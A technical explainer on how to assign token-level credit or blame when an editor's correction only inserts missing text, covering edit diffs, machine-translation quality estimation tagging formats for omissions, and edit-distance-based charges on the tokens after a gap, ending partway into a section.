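# Omission errors in learning from edits: assigning credit when a correction only adds text

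## Corrections that only add text

An omission error occurs when an output lacks required content. A language model makes this error when it writes a summary without the main finding or a medical answer without the necessary warning. The output can be wrong even if every word in it is correct. An editor fixes the error with an insertion-only correction, which adds the missing text without deleting or replacing any of the original.

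Some methods for training models on corrections compare the original output with the corrected one and turn each difference into a score for a single token, the word or piece of a word that a model handles as one unit. If the editor deleted a wrong word, the method penalizes that word. But if the editor only added words, the original contains no wrong word, and it is not obvious which token to penalize. This is an example of what machine learning researchers call credit assignment, the problem of deciding which of many choices deserves credit or blame for a result.

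### How a model writes a text

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one token from this distribution, here "all", and appends it. The model then computes a new distribution for the longer text, the software draws "the", and so on. *Definitions*, an appendix to Nathan Lambert's online textbook on training with human feedback, gives the probability of the whole text as the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

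The model also stops by drawing a token from its vocabulary, the end token (often written EOS), unless it reaches a length limit first. At each position before that limit, the model can therefore either stop or continue.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes writing as a series of decisions. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the only effect of an action is to append that token. The possible actions are the tokens in the vocabulary, so there is no action for leaving something out. A model omits a phrase by choosing other tokens at each point where the phrase could have begun, and those tokens may all be good.

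### How training changes the probabilities

In reinforcement learning, the model writes outputs, a scoring procedure gives them rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make choices with high rewards more probable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes the update for each token as the direction of adjustment that would make the token more probable, multiplied by a number for how good the choice was. A positive number makes the token more probable in that context, and a negative number makes it less probable.

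Many algorithms use the advantage as that number. The advantage measures how much better or worse a token did than expected:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the text so far, a is the chosen token, Q is the expected reward after choosing a, and V is the expected reward before choosing. Suppose a model has written "Take two tablets" and its next token is "daily" 60% of the time and "with" 40% of the time. The average reward is 0.4 after "daily" and 0.9 after "with", so V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6. The advantage, Q − V, is therefore −0.2 for "daily" and +0.3 for "with".

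The update covers only tokens the model sampled. Because probabilities sum to one, any probability "daily" loses goes to other tokens, but a low score for "daily" doesn't identify which of them should get it.

A sequence-level reward is one score for the whole output, while a token-level reward is a score for a single token. *TLCR* (2024), short for "token-level continuous reward", defines both formally. With a sequence-level reward, the last token receives the score and every earlier token receives zero. In the simplest token-level scheme, positive tokens receive +1, negative tokens −1 and neutral tokens 0.

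A reward given at the end of an output also affects earlier tokens, because the algorithm spreads the final score backwards. As Lambert explains, proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional model to predict the reward still to come at each token, so every token gets its own advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use that model and gives every token in an output the same advantage. When an incomplete label gets a poor score under GRPO, "Take" and "daily" therefore get the same negative advantage, which pushes down the probability of both.

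### From an edit diff to token scores

To learn from a correction, a program first computes an edit diff, the list of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original output into the corrected one. Many lists can do this, so programs look for a shortest one. Jurafsky's lecture slides define the minimum edit distance as the smallest number of these operations that turns one string into another. This is the Levenshtein distance in its usual form, which counts every operation as one. Teufel (2014), in *Addendum to Lecture 3*, gives an example of each operation: "dog" becomes "do" by one deletion, "cat" becomes "cart" by one insertion, and "cat" becomes "cut" by one replacement.

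The standard algorithm fills in a table. Each cell holds the fewest edits needed to turn the first i tokens of one text into the first j tokens of the other. The program computes this number from three neighbouring cells, which correspond to deleting a token, inserting one, or pairing two tokens. Deletions and insertions each count as one edit, and a pairing counts as one only if the tokens differ. The last cell gives the edit distance between the full texts, and the path to it gives the diff.

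The same procedure works on words or tokens instead of letters. *TLCR* uses the diff to label deleted and substituted tokens in the original as negative, added and replacement tokens in the corrected text as positive, and all other tokens in both texts as neutral. (Two other 2024 papers, *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* and *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, also concentrate training on the edited parts.) The table applies this rule to three corrections of a medicine label, with each word as one token and scores of +1, −1 and 0.

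| Operation | Original | Corrected text | Scores in the original | Scores in the corrected text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Take three tablets daily | Take two tablets daily | "three" −1, others 0 | "two" +1, others 0 |
| Deletion | Take two large tablets daily | Take two tablets daily | "large" −1, others 0 | all 0 |
| Insertion | Take two tablets daily | Take two tablets with food daily | all 0 | "with" +1, "food" +1, others 0 |

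The original contains a token to penalize in the first two rows but not in the third. The third original's four zeros are the same scores a perfect label would receive from an editor who found nothing to change, so the scores on the original do not distinguish an incomplete label from a complete one.

The shortest diff of an insertion-only correction never contains a deletion or a substitution, so a better diff algorithm would not help. An insertion adds one token, a deletion removes one, and a substitution leaves the length unchanged, so going from four tokens to six takes at least two insertions. If the corrected text contains all the original tokens in order, two insertions are enough, and any other operation would make the diff longer.

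The diff contains the information that the scores lose. It lists the inserted words and gives the gap, the position between two adjacent tokens of the original where the missing text belongs. In the label, the gap is between "tablets" and "daily". The following token is the first original token after the gap, here "daily", which the model produced instead of the missing content. The Levenshtein distance also reflects the omission, since it is 2 for the incomplete label and 0 for a complete one. Clay and colleagues use the distance this way, to score an entire output, and note that it does not supply a reward for each token.

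Even the position of the gap can be ambiguous. Suppose an answer ends with "Finish the course." and the editor adds "Do not drink alcohol." after it. The program can match the original's final full stop to the full stop of either sentence with the same number of insertions. If it matches the first, the gap comes after the original's full stop, right before the end token. If it matches the second, the gap comes just before the original's full stop. A penalty on the token after the gap would therefore fall on a different token in each case, even though the correction is the same.

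### Three running examples

Three cases will serve throughout.

- Example A is the label. A model writes "Take two tablets daily" and a pharmacist corrects it to "Take two tablets with food daily". The pharmacy prints its labels in a fixed order (amount, manner, frequency), so the phrase has one right place.
- Example B is a skipped step. An agent, a language model that can carry out actions through software, handles a customer's request for a refund. It reads the message, looks up the order, issues the refund and confirms the payment. It never verified the customer's identity. A supervisor who corrects the record inserts the verification before the refund.
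- Example C is a missing caveat. A user asks how to take a prescribed medicine. The model's answer gives the dose, the times and the length of the course correctly, but it lacks the warning "Do not drink alcohol". An editor could put the warning at the start, after the dose or at the end, and each version would be a good answer.

In example A, the label's format makes one position special. In example B, the order of events matters more than the wording. The agent may verify the customer before or after it looks up the order, as long as it does so before any money leaves the account. In example C, the only deadline is the end of the answer. The editor still has to put the insertion in one place, so the diff shows a single gap even though several positions would have worked.

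### Absent according to what

Any text leaves out infinitely many things. The label "Take two tablets daily" does not mention food, the manufacturer's address, or the boiling point of water. Only the missing mention of food is an error, and only because someone has decided that the label must include it. If patients can take this medicine on an empty stomach, the label is complete as written.

An omission error therefore exists only relative to a reference, which can be a corrected text, a source document or a list of requirements. In example A, the reference could be the manufacturer's leaflet. In example B, it could be the company's refund policy, and a shop whose policy is to refund small sums without checks would find nothing wrong with what the agent did. In example C, a clinician might list the warnings that belong in any answer about the medicine. Judging a statement false also requires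 a reference, but the reviewer can start from words in the output. To find an omission, the reviewer has to read the reference and notice what the output lacks.

*Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2022) defines an omission as content that appears in a reference summary but is missing from the model's summary, so what counts as an omission depends on the reference. In one of its dialogues, Adam and Karen suspect that their friend May has depression. The reference summary says that Adam and Karen are worried about May, and that Karen will ask a friend who is a psychologist for advice. The model's summary leaves out Adam, the worry and the friend's profession, which all count as omissions. It also says that Karen suggested a specialist and May refused, which the reference summary does not mention. If the model's summary were the reference, leaving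 out the refusal would count as an omission.

The choice of reference also affects how common omissions appear to be. Zou and colleagues found omissions in at least 70% of the summaries by the pretrained models they tested, and in almost 90% for two of their five collections of dialogues. The models were small by present standards, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems. The figures also include every departure from a single reference summary, and another competent writer might have chosen other details.

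An insertion-only correction supplies its own reference, since the added text is what the original lacked. But the diff doesn't show whether the editor added a sentence because a policy demands it or because the text reads better that way. Unless the editor records which is which, a method that treats every insertion as the repair of an error will train the model to include optional extras as strongly as a safety warning. Omissions are also hard to annotate because the missing text has no place in the output. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had annotators mark false or irrelevant passages where they occurred, but recorded missing information for the output as a whole.

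### Where the penalty goes, and what the model learns to write

Once a reference establishes that something is missing, two easily confused questions remain: which position receives the penalty, and whether training shows the model what should have been there.

A penalty on "daily" in example A answers the first question but not the second. It makes "daily" less probable after "Take two tablets" and moves the probability to other tokens that the model might write there. One of them is "with", but others are "every" and "each", which don't supply the missing instruction about food. Training the model to imitate the corrected label instead raises the probability of "with food", without needing to penalize any token of the original. Textbooks on reinforcement learning make the same distinction more generally, between evaluative feedback, which grades the action that the learner took, and instructive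 feedback, which gives the correct action.

The second question matters most when the model hardly ever writes the missing content on its own. Clay and colleagues tested what models can learn from a score alone in such a case. Apart from a length penalty, models received a reward of one if their output contained a specific film quotation word for word, and zero otherwise. A model that already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time made no progress for some 40 training steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. Because the models also differed in size, that comparison proves little by itself, so the researchers also used prior training to raise or lower the quotation's probability. The versions with a raised probability learned quickly, while those with a probability near zero failed because they never produced the quotation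 and so never earned the reward.

A film quotation is a toy task, but the mechanism is general. If none of the labels a model writes during training contains "with food", the model is never rewarded for including the phrase, and a penalty for leaving it out falls on all the labels equally. Clay and colleagues add that this limit applies only to sparse rewards. With a reward that gives partial credit for getting closer, such as one computed from the edit distance, models can learn behaviour that they almost never showed before. But the program needs the target text to compute that distance, so the missing content enters training through the score.

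Methods differ in where they assign credit for a correction that only adds text. The credit can go to the inserted words in the corrected text, to the token beside the gap, or to the final position, which holds the end token and any score for the whole output. A developer can also make the original and its correction into a preference pair, two outputs for one prompt with one marked as better. Another option is to compare outputs within a sample group, several outputs that the model wrote for the same prompt, if some include content that the others omit.

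## How annotators record something that is missing

Machine translation researchers have had to record omissions for years, because a translation can read well and still leave out part of the source text. Much of this work comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs yearly competitions called shared tasks. In its quality estimation task, a program judges a translation without seeing a correct one. To score these programs, the organisers ask people to edit machine translations. The organisers then align each translation with its edited version and turn the differences into labels.

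Example A fits this setting if the medicine label is a translation. Suppose the German original is "Täglich zwei Tabletten mit dem Essen einnehmen" and the machine writes "Take two tablets daily". Nothing in the English corresponds to "mit dem Essen", so a translator inserts "with food". A full record of this error would include the position, size, and content of the missing text and the severity of the omission. The edit diff contains all of these except the severity, and the formats that annotators use often contain less.

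### Gap tags

The most direct solution is to tag every gap as well as every word, marking each OK or BAD. As Fan, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *"Bilingual Expert" Can Find Translation Errors*, there is one gap before the first word and one after each word, so a translation of T words has T + 1 gap tags. Example A has four words, all tagged OK, and five gaps, tagged OK, OK, OK, BAD, OK. Unlike scores on the words alone, the gap tags distinguish the incomplete label from a complete one.

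*OpenKiwi* (Kepler, Trénous and colleagues, 2019), a paper on an open-source quality estimation toolkit, gives a longer example from the WMT 2018 data. An editor corrected a German translation with four insertions, one deletion and three replacements. The edited sentence has 12 words, so the edit rate is 8/12, or 66.7%. Word tags on the translation mark only the deletion and the replacements. Without gap tags, the annotation of the translation would omit the four insertions, which are half of the edits.

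A gap tag doesn't show how many words are missing. This was a problem for Esplà-Gomis, Sánchez-Martínez and Forcada (2018), who estimated edit rates from predicted tags in *UAlacant machine translation quality estimation at WMT 2018*. They counted a BAD word followed by a BAD gap as one replacement and any other BAD gap as one inserted word, then divided the number of edits by the length of the machine translation. For example A, this method gives one edit for four words, or 25%. The true rate is two edits for the six words of the corrected label, or 33%.

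A gap can be labeled BAD even when no content is missing. Fan and colleagues note that the WMT labels count a misplaced word as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. If the machine writes "Take two daily tablets" and the editor moves "daily" to the end, the gap after "tablets" can become BAD even though the translation already contained the word.

Converting annotations into OK and BAD tags also discards their severity. In *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT19 Translation Quality Estimation Shared Task*, Kepler, Trénous and colleagues (2019) worked on a document-level task in which human annotators had marked each error as minor, major or critical. They converted these annotations into tags, marking a gap BAD only if an annotation began and ended exactly at its borders, and trained a model on the tags. When they converted the model's predictions back into annotations, they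 had no severity information, so they labelled every error "major", the level of 84% of the human annotations.

### The token to the right

Tagging both words and gaps takes nine labels for a four-word translation. The 2022 WMT quality estimation task used a more compact convention, which Zerva and colleagues describe in its findings paper. If text is missing, the token to the right of the gap receives the BAD tag. In example A, that token is "daily". An omission at the end of a translation has no word to its right, so the organisers append an end token to every translation and mark that instead. A translation of T tokens then has T + 1 tokens for its T + 1 gaps, one to the right of each gap.

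The convention records where the gap is but gives two kinds of error the same tag. Suppose the machine had written "Take two tablets with food hourly". "Hourly" would be tagged BAD because it is wrong, whereas "daily" in example A is tagged BAD because text is missing before it. If "daily" were also wrong, its tag would be the same. A training method that penalized every BAD token would therefore penalize "daily" in example A, even though the word is correct.

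Software researchers face a similar problem in fault localization, which ranks the statements of a program by how likely they are to contain a bug. When a fix only adds code, the original program contains no faulty statement to find. *Evaluating and Improving Fault Localization* (Pearson et al., 2017) discusses these cases as faults of omission. A natural rule is to treat the statement immediately after the inserted code as faulty. But the same code could often go in several places, so a tool that points to another suitable place is not wrong. The missing warning in example C could also go in several places, and under the right-hand rule its BAD tag falls on whichever token follows the place the editor chose.

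### Severity without a position

Other formats record how serious an omission is, but not where it occurred. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a procedure in which annotators highlight errors in a translation, grade each one as minor or major, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. Annotators can't highlight missing words. They could have marked the omission in the source text, but the researchers wanted a procedure that also worked for audio and video translation, so they added a special tag for omissions.

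In one of their examples, the source begins with a speaker label, "(PERSON2)", which the German translation leaves out. The [missing] tag is at the end of the translation, although the speaker label belongs at the start. Annotated the same way, example A would be "Take two tablets daily [missing]", and the error's severity would be major if the medicine is harmful on an empty stomach.

The lack of a tag is weak evidence that a translation is complete. Kocmi and colleagues tested their annotators' attention by replacing parts of some translations with random words. Annotators marked the planted error in only 56% of cases, though they scored the damaged translation below the original in 86%. The researchers planted no omissions, so the test doesn't measure how often annotators miss those, which, unlike the planted errors, aren't visible on the page.

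WMT (2026) uses an even simpler format in its current error detection task. Each segment, which may contain several sentences, has one omission field with the value null, minor or major. For example A the value would be "major". If the machine had also left out a minor remark about storage, the segment would still have only one value, so the field doesn't show how many omissions there are. Participants can't record an omission's position elsewhere in their submission, because every error span must end after it starts and a gap has no length.

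The omission field's effect on a participant's result is also unclear. The main metric pairs the predicted error spans with the human ones and measures how many characters they share, but WMT's task description doesn't explain how the field enters this calculation. WMT also converts submissions into entries for a related task on finding error-free segments. It counts a segment as error-free if it has no predicted errors and as faulty if it has at least one predicted span. Neither rule covers a segment whose only predicted error is an omission.

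### An empty pair of tags

A format can record both the position and the severity of an omission if it allows a mark of zero length. Yeom, Ryu and colleagues (2025) built such a format for their WMT 2025 entry, described in *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs*. They prompted OpenAI's o3 to copy the translation with a numbered pair of tags around each error, and to list each error's severity and category. For an omission, the model places an empty pair of tags where the missing text should go.

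Their illustration is a German sentence about a man who arrived on Tuesday but forgot to bring the documents, translated as "He arrived on Monday but forgot the documents." One pair of tags encloses "Monday", a major mistranslation. An empty pair between "forgot" and "the" has the label "minor" and the category "omission". Example A would have an empty pair between "tablets" and "daily", but this kind of record still doesn't contain the missing words.

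Yeom and colleagues compared their tags with two alternatives, quoting the faulty text and giving its character positions. A quotation may occur more than once in the translation, and for an omission there is nothing to quote. Models often get character positions wrong. With o3, the tags reached an F1 score of about 27, against 23 for character positions and 20 for quotations. (F1 combines precision, the share of reported errors that are real, with recall, the share of real errors that the model reports.) With GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, the tags were no better than quotations.

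These scores don't show whether the tags help with omissions, though. The official scorer counted errors at each character of the translation and ignored the omissions in the human annotations. An empty pair of tags covers no characters, so it could not affect the score.

The standard file format in grammatical error correction, M2, records the inserted text as well as marking that something was missing. It lists each edit's start, end and replacement text. For an insertion, the start and end are the same. In example A, the edit would start and end at position 3, after the third word, and its text would be "with food".

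### Marks on the source text

Annotators can also mark the source words that the machine failed to translate. In the WMT 2018 data that Kepler and colleagues used for OpenKiwi, source words have their own tags, and a word is tagged BAD if the translation omits it or gets it wrong. In example A, the BAD words would be "mit dem Essen". These tags show what is missing and roughly how much, but not where it belongs in the English sentence. They also require a source that contains the missing content. For a medicine label, that source could be the manufacturer's leaflet, but an answer to a user's question may not have one.

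A BAD tag on a source word can mean that the machine either omitted the word or mistranslated it. *Extending Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Assistance* (Wei, Utsuro and Nagata, 2022) proposes separating the two cases by linking each source word to its counterpart in the translation. If a BAD source word is linked to a BAD word in the translation, the editor needs to replace something. If it is linked to nothing, the editor needs to insert something, and a further link connects the source word to the gap where its translation should go. In example A, this link would connect "mit dem Essen" to the gap between "tablets" and "daily", recording both the content and the position.

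A comment in ordinary language can contain the same information, but annotators don't have to name what is missing. For *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues (2026) collected short comments on English-to-Malayalam translations. One source sentence says that train passengers will have to pay a bit more to travel in air-conditioned and first-class carriages, but the translation only says that ticket prices will rise slightly. One annotator quoted the missing phrase, while another wrote only "Missed some parts".

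Sindhujan and colleagues then trained Gemma 3, a small language model with four billion parameters, to predict human quality scores. When the prompt included the annotators' remarks, the rank correlation between predicted and human scores was 0.57. With OK and BAD tags on the translated words it was 0.33, and with neither it was 0.24. But the remarks had an advantage because they came from the same annotators who gave the scores. They also covered every kind of error, so the result doesn't show how much the model gained from remarks about omissions.

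The table compares the formats on example A.

| Format | Record for example A | Position | Size | Severity | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit diff | Insert "with food" after "tablets" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gap tags | Gap between "tablets" and "daily" is BAD | Yes | No | No | No |
| Right-hand rule | "daily" is BAD | Yes, but mixed with errors in the word itself | No | No | No |
| Error Span Annotation | [missing], major | No | No | Yes | No |
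| Empty pair of tags | Empty pair between "tablets" and "daily", major | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Source tags | "mit dem Essen" is BAD | Only in the source | Approximately | No | Yes |
| Free remark | Missed "with food" | If the annotator gives it | If the annotator gives it | If the annotator gives it | If the annotator gives it |
| WMT 2026 omission field | major | No | No | One value per segment | No |

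### How common bad gaps are

Published test scores make it possible to estimate how often a gap is BAD. Fan and colleagues report two F1 scores for their gap labels on English-to-German translations from WMT 2018: 0.511 for the BAD tags and 0.978 for the OK tags. Let TP be the number of BAD gaps that the program labelled correctly, TN the number of OK gaps that it labelled correctly, and E the number of mistakes. The scores are then

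F1(BAD) = 2TP / (2TP + E)

F1(OK) = 2TN / (2TN + E)

For every 1,000 correctly labelled OK gaps, these equations give about 44 mistakes and 23 correctly labelled BAD gaps. Each mistake is either a BAD gap that the program missed or an OK gap that it flagged. The true number of BAD gaps is therefore between 23 and 67 out of 1,067, or about 2% to 6%. The same calculation for the words in these translations gives a BAD share of 13% to 26%.

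A translation of 20 words has 21 gaps, so at these rates it would average 0.5 to 1.3 BAD gaps. Insertions are thus a regular part of editing, even though most gaps need none. But these rates don't measure how many corrections consist only of insertions, because an editor who adds a word often changes others in the same sentence, as in the OpenKiwi example. The rates also count words that the editor only moved.

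Some insertions are also optional. In the English-to-Chinese data, Wei and colleagues found many cases where the editor had added a particle or a word such as "this" to an already acceptable translation, and the gaps where those words were added still count as BAD.

### How well programs find gaps

Programs find BAD gaps less reliably than BAD words. The usual WMT measure in 2018 was the product of the F1 scores for OK and BAD, with a maximum of 100. On that year's English-to-German test data, OpenKiwi scored 62.7 on words and 52.1 on gaps for translations by an older statistical system. For translations by a neural system, it scored 44.8 on words and 22.9 on gaps. Fan and colleagues' program showed a similar difference on the English-to-German data, scoring 60.7 on words and 50.0 on gaps.

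The score on neural translations may be low because they tend to be fluent, so a missing phrase doesn't break the grammar. But OpenKiwi also had only about half as many edited neural translations to learn from.

The pattern holds across more languages. Esplà-Gomis and colleagues tested their program on six data sets, and its F1 score for BAD tags was lower on gaps than on words in all of them. The difference was small for English-to-German statistical translation (0.33 against 0.35) and large for English-to-Latvian neural translation (0.17 against 0.44). Gap scores were lower even though the program was comparatively good at gaps, ranking first on them in three of the six data sets.

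Part of the difference arises because BAD gaps are rarer than BAD words. Suppose a program catches every BAD item but also flags 5% of the OK ones. If 20% of 1,000 words are BAD, it flags 200 words correctly and 40 wrongly, so 83% of its warnings are right. If 4% of 1,000 gaps are BAD, it flags 40 gaps correctly and 48 wrongly, so only 45% of its warnings are right. The program is equally good at telling OK from BAD in both cases, but an editor would find its warnings about gaps much less useful.

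Because so few gaps are tagged BAD, a program can do well in a competition by never reporting one. Wei and colleagues tested their models on the WMT 2020 task, which scored entries by the correlation between predicted and true tags. They got their best results when they set every gap tag to OK. This way, their English-to-Chinese model would have ranked second on the leaderboard for tags on the translation.

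The researchers' models were poor at predicting where insertions belonged. For English to German, the F1 score was between 0.16 and 0.18 on gaps that needed an insertion, compared with about 0.5 on words that needed a replacement. For English to Chinese, the score on gaps was 0.04. The German model did better with regular patterns, such as a verb form that belongs just before the final full stop. The Chinese model often flagged the gap next to a correctly translated word, and the researchers suspect that the editors' unnecessary additions caused this.

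### Why an absence is hard to detect

The programs in these competitions were small by present standards, but larger language models have had trouble with omissions too. *AbsenceBench* (Fu et al., 2025) gave models a document and a copy with parts removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed code changes from GitHub. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, reached an F1 score of only 69.6%, although the documents averaged 5,000 tokens. More recent models may do better.

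Fu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to attention, the mechanism by which a language model computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and combines information from the relevant tokens. The model can attend to a wrong word because it is a token in the text, but a removed line leaves no token in the edited copy. To notice the absence, the model has to look for the original line in the copy and detect that it is missing.

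To test this explanation, the researchers put a placeholder wherever they had removed text. The models' scores rose considerably, as expected if the models had lacked a position to attend to. However, a placeholder also shows where text is missing, which makes the task easier whatever the cause of the difficulty. Ordinary users can't add placeholders unless they already know where the omissions are.

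A fairer aid would put a marker in every gap, whether or not something is missing there. This would give the model a position to attend to without hinting at the answer. Some quality estimation programs have used such gap tokens, but Wei and colleagues tried them and got worse results. This suggests that a position alone is not enough, though it doesn't refute the explanation based on attention, because their models were much smaller than those in *AbsenceBench* and had a different task.

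Another approach is to build a model that predicts insertions directly. *Levenshtein Training for Word-level Quality Estimation* (Ding, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) points out that most translation models cannot predict whether words are missing at a given place. The researchers used a Levenshtein Transformer, which writes a translation by repeatedly deleting and inserting tokens. One component of this model decides whether to insert something between each pair of neighbouring tokens. They trained this component to produce gap tags and the deletion component to produce word tags.

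On the English-to-German data from WMT 2020, their best model reached a correlation of 0.589 with the true tags, compared with 0.555 for the same model without Levenshtein training and 0.597 for the competition winner. On English to Chinese, the researchers beat the winner by 0.646 to 0.610. They didn't report separate scores for gaps and words, so the improvement may have come mostly from finding wrong words.

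This difficulty does not arise when a corrected text is available. In *AbsenceBench*, an ordinary diff program could have found every removed part, because the copy was otherwise identical to the original. A diff can also find everything inserted by a correction that only adds text. A detector is necessary only when nobody has yet corrected the output and the reference is something else, such as a source in another language or a list of requirements.

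## The point at which an omission becomes an error

A diff records where an editor put the missing text, but that isn't always where the model went wrong. In example C, the answer became faulty only when the model ended it without the warning. One way to find the responsible token is to estimate, at each step, how good the finished output could still be. A token that lowers the best possible result gets a penalty equal to the drop.

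### The best score still attainable

Let s be the text so far, and let B(s) be the highest final score of any complete output that begins with s. If the model then writes the token a, the charge on that token is

c(s, a) = B(s) − B(s + a)

where s + a is the text with the new token appended. If a is the end token, the output is complete and B(s + a) is its actual score.

A charge is never negative, because every output that begins with s + a also begins with s. The charges on a complete output add up to B at the start minus the final score. If a perfect output was possible at the start, this sum is the whole shortfall from a perfect score, with each loss counted once. For a model that always continues in the best possible way, the charge is the advantage with its sign reversed.

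In *Task Loss Estimation for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Serdyuk and colleagues (2015) applied this idea to speech recognition. They defined the "optimistic task loss" of an unfinished transcript as the fewest errors it could have once completed, and trained a network to predict how much each next character would raise that number. Their system had a character error rate of 5.9%, compared with 6.8% for the baseline, but most of this advantage disappeared when they added a separate language model to both systems.

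The principle appeared earlier in parsing, where a program links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically. *A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing* (Goldberg and Nivre, 2012) scores a finished parse by the number of correct links it lacks. An action's loss is the increase it causes in the smallest number of missing links the parser can still achieve. In one example, the parser reads "He wrote her a letter" and moves past "her" without linking it to "wrote". The parser can no longer make that link, so the action's loss is 1. If the parser later links "her" to "letter", that link is wrong but its loss is 0, because the correct link was already impossible. Training parsers with these losses raised their accuracy by more than 1.2 percentage points on average.

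### Example A step by step

One way to apply the principle to an edit is to score the text by its edit distance from the reference, where lower is better. A program then needs the smallest distance that any continuation could achieve. Sabour, Chan and Norouzi (2018) showed in *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning* that the standard edit-distance table already contains this number. Each row compares the text so far with every beginning of the reference, and the smallest number in the row is the best attainable distance.

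Any path through the table to the final distance must cross the row for the current text. The numbers along a path never decrease, so the final distance can't be lower than that row's minimum. The model can achieve this minimum by copying the rest of the reference, starting from the column where the minimum occurs.

In example A, the reference is "Take two tablets with food daily". Each row below adds one token of the model's label, and each numbered column adds one word of the reference.

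| Token added | (none) | Take | two | tablets | with | food | daily | Best attainable | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | |
| Take | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| two | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| tablets | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| daily | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| end token | | | | | | | 2 | 2 | 1 |

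After "Take two tablets", the model can still produce the correct label, "Take two tablets with food daily". Once it writes "daily" next, one of the best labels it can still produce is "Take two tablets daily with food daily", which has one extra word, so the distance is at least 1. If it ends the label there instead, "with food" is missing and the distance is 2. One unit of the charge therefore falls on "daily" and one on the end token.

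A simpler rule would reward each token for bringing the text closer to the whole reference. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) describes a reward based on this comparison and reports that the reward could rank an output with more errors above one with fewer. In example A, the "daily" column of the table shows the distance to the whole reference, which falls from 6 to 2, one unit per word. "Daily" therefore gets the same reward as "Take", and the rule penalizes no token for the omission.

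Sabour and colleagues' method, Optimal Completion Distillation, lets the model write an output and then trains it, at each position, towards the tokens that carry no charge. It doesn't use the charges as penalties. After "Take two tablets", the only such token is "with". After "daily", there are two: "with", which begins the missing phrase, and "food", which comes next if "daily" is counted as a wrong version of "with". Each gets half the target probability. Training therefore shows the model the missing content both at the gap and after it.

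On recordings of the *Wall Street Journal*, this method had a word error rate of 9.3%, compared with 10.6% for ordinary training on the correct transcripts. The researchers also tried training towards only one of the best next tokens, the one that would make the finished text shortest. In example A, that version would teach "food" but not "with" after "daily". Its error rate was 12.7%. These results support keeping all the best continuations as targets, but they come from transcription, where the words have one correct order. The error rates also combine missing, extra and wrong words, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer omissions.

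### The general case

Suppose a correction only inserts k words, all in one place, n words of the original follow the gap, and none of those n words is among the inserted ones. Then the first min(k, n) tokens after the gap carry one unit each. If k is greater than n, the end token carries the remaining k − n.

To derive this, suppose that the model has written j words past the gap. It has two obvious ways to continue:

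- It can write the missing passage now and then repeat the j words in their proper place. The output has j surplus words, so the distance is j.
- It can carry on without the missing passage. The output lacks k words, so the distance is k.

The best attainable distance is therefore at most the smaller of j and k, and no other continuation does better. If the diff matches none of the j words with an identical word after the gap in the reference, it has to delete or replace all of them, which takes at least j edits. If it does match one, the whole missing passage comes before that word in the reference. Nothing the model wrote between the gap and that word matches the missing passage, so the passage's k words need at least k edits.

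The best attainable distance thus rises by one with each word after the gap until it reaches k or there are no more words. The final distance is k, so the end token receives any units not assigned to earlier tokens. In example A, k is 2 and n is 1, so "daily" and the end token receive one unit each, as in the table. If the label had been "Take two tablets daily for ten days", "daily" and "for" would receive one unit each and the end token none. If nothing follows the gap, the end token receives all k units.

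The condition about shared words matters in the earlier example, where the editor adds "Do not drink alcohol." after "Finish the course." A diff program can place the gap before or after the original's full stop. If the gap comes before it, the formula would charge the full stop one unit, but the formula doesn't apply because the inserted text also contains a full stop. The table gives the correct result directly. The reference begins with the original's full text, including its full stop, so nothing is lost until the end token, which carries all five units (four words and a full stop). The charges depend only on the two texts, not on which of the shortest diffs the program chooses.

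Bahdanau and colleagues point out that an ordinary token can change the best attainable edit distance by at most one, while the end token can change it by any amount. They capped the end token's value at five in training, because predicting larger numbers exactly would waste the network's capacity. With that cap, the end token gets the same training target whether a transcript stops six words early or sixty.

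Edit distance also spreads the penalty for a long omission over words that have little to do with it. If a ten-word warning is missing from the middle of a long leaflet, each of the ten words after the gap receives one unit of the penalty. Only the first was written where the warning should have begun. The other nine are penalized because each adds to the text the model would have to repeat if it went back to insert the warning.

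In some speech recognizers, it is more obvious where to assign the penalty for a missing word. The model in *Edit Distance based RL for RNNT decoding* (2023) can choose a "blank" action, which adds no text. The method computes how much each action increases the edit distance, so both blanks and written tokens receive a training signal. An ordinary language model has no blank action, so the penalty for a missing word has to be assigned to a token it wrote.

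### When the content can still come later

Edit distance treats the position of the inserted text as fixed. Many requirements are looser, and the charge then moves.

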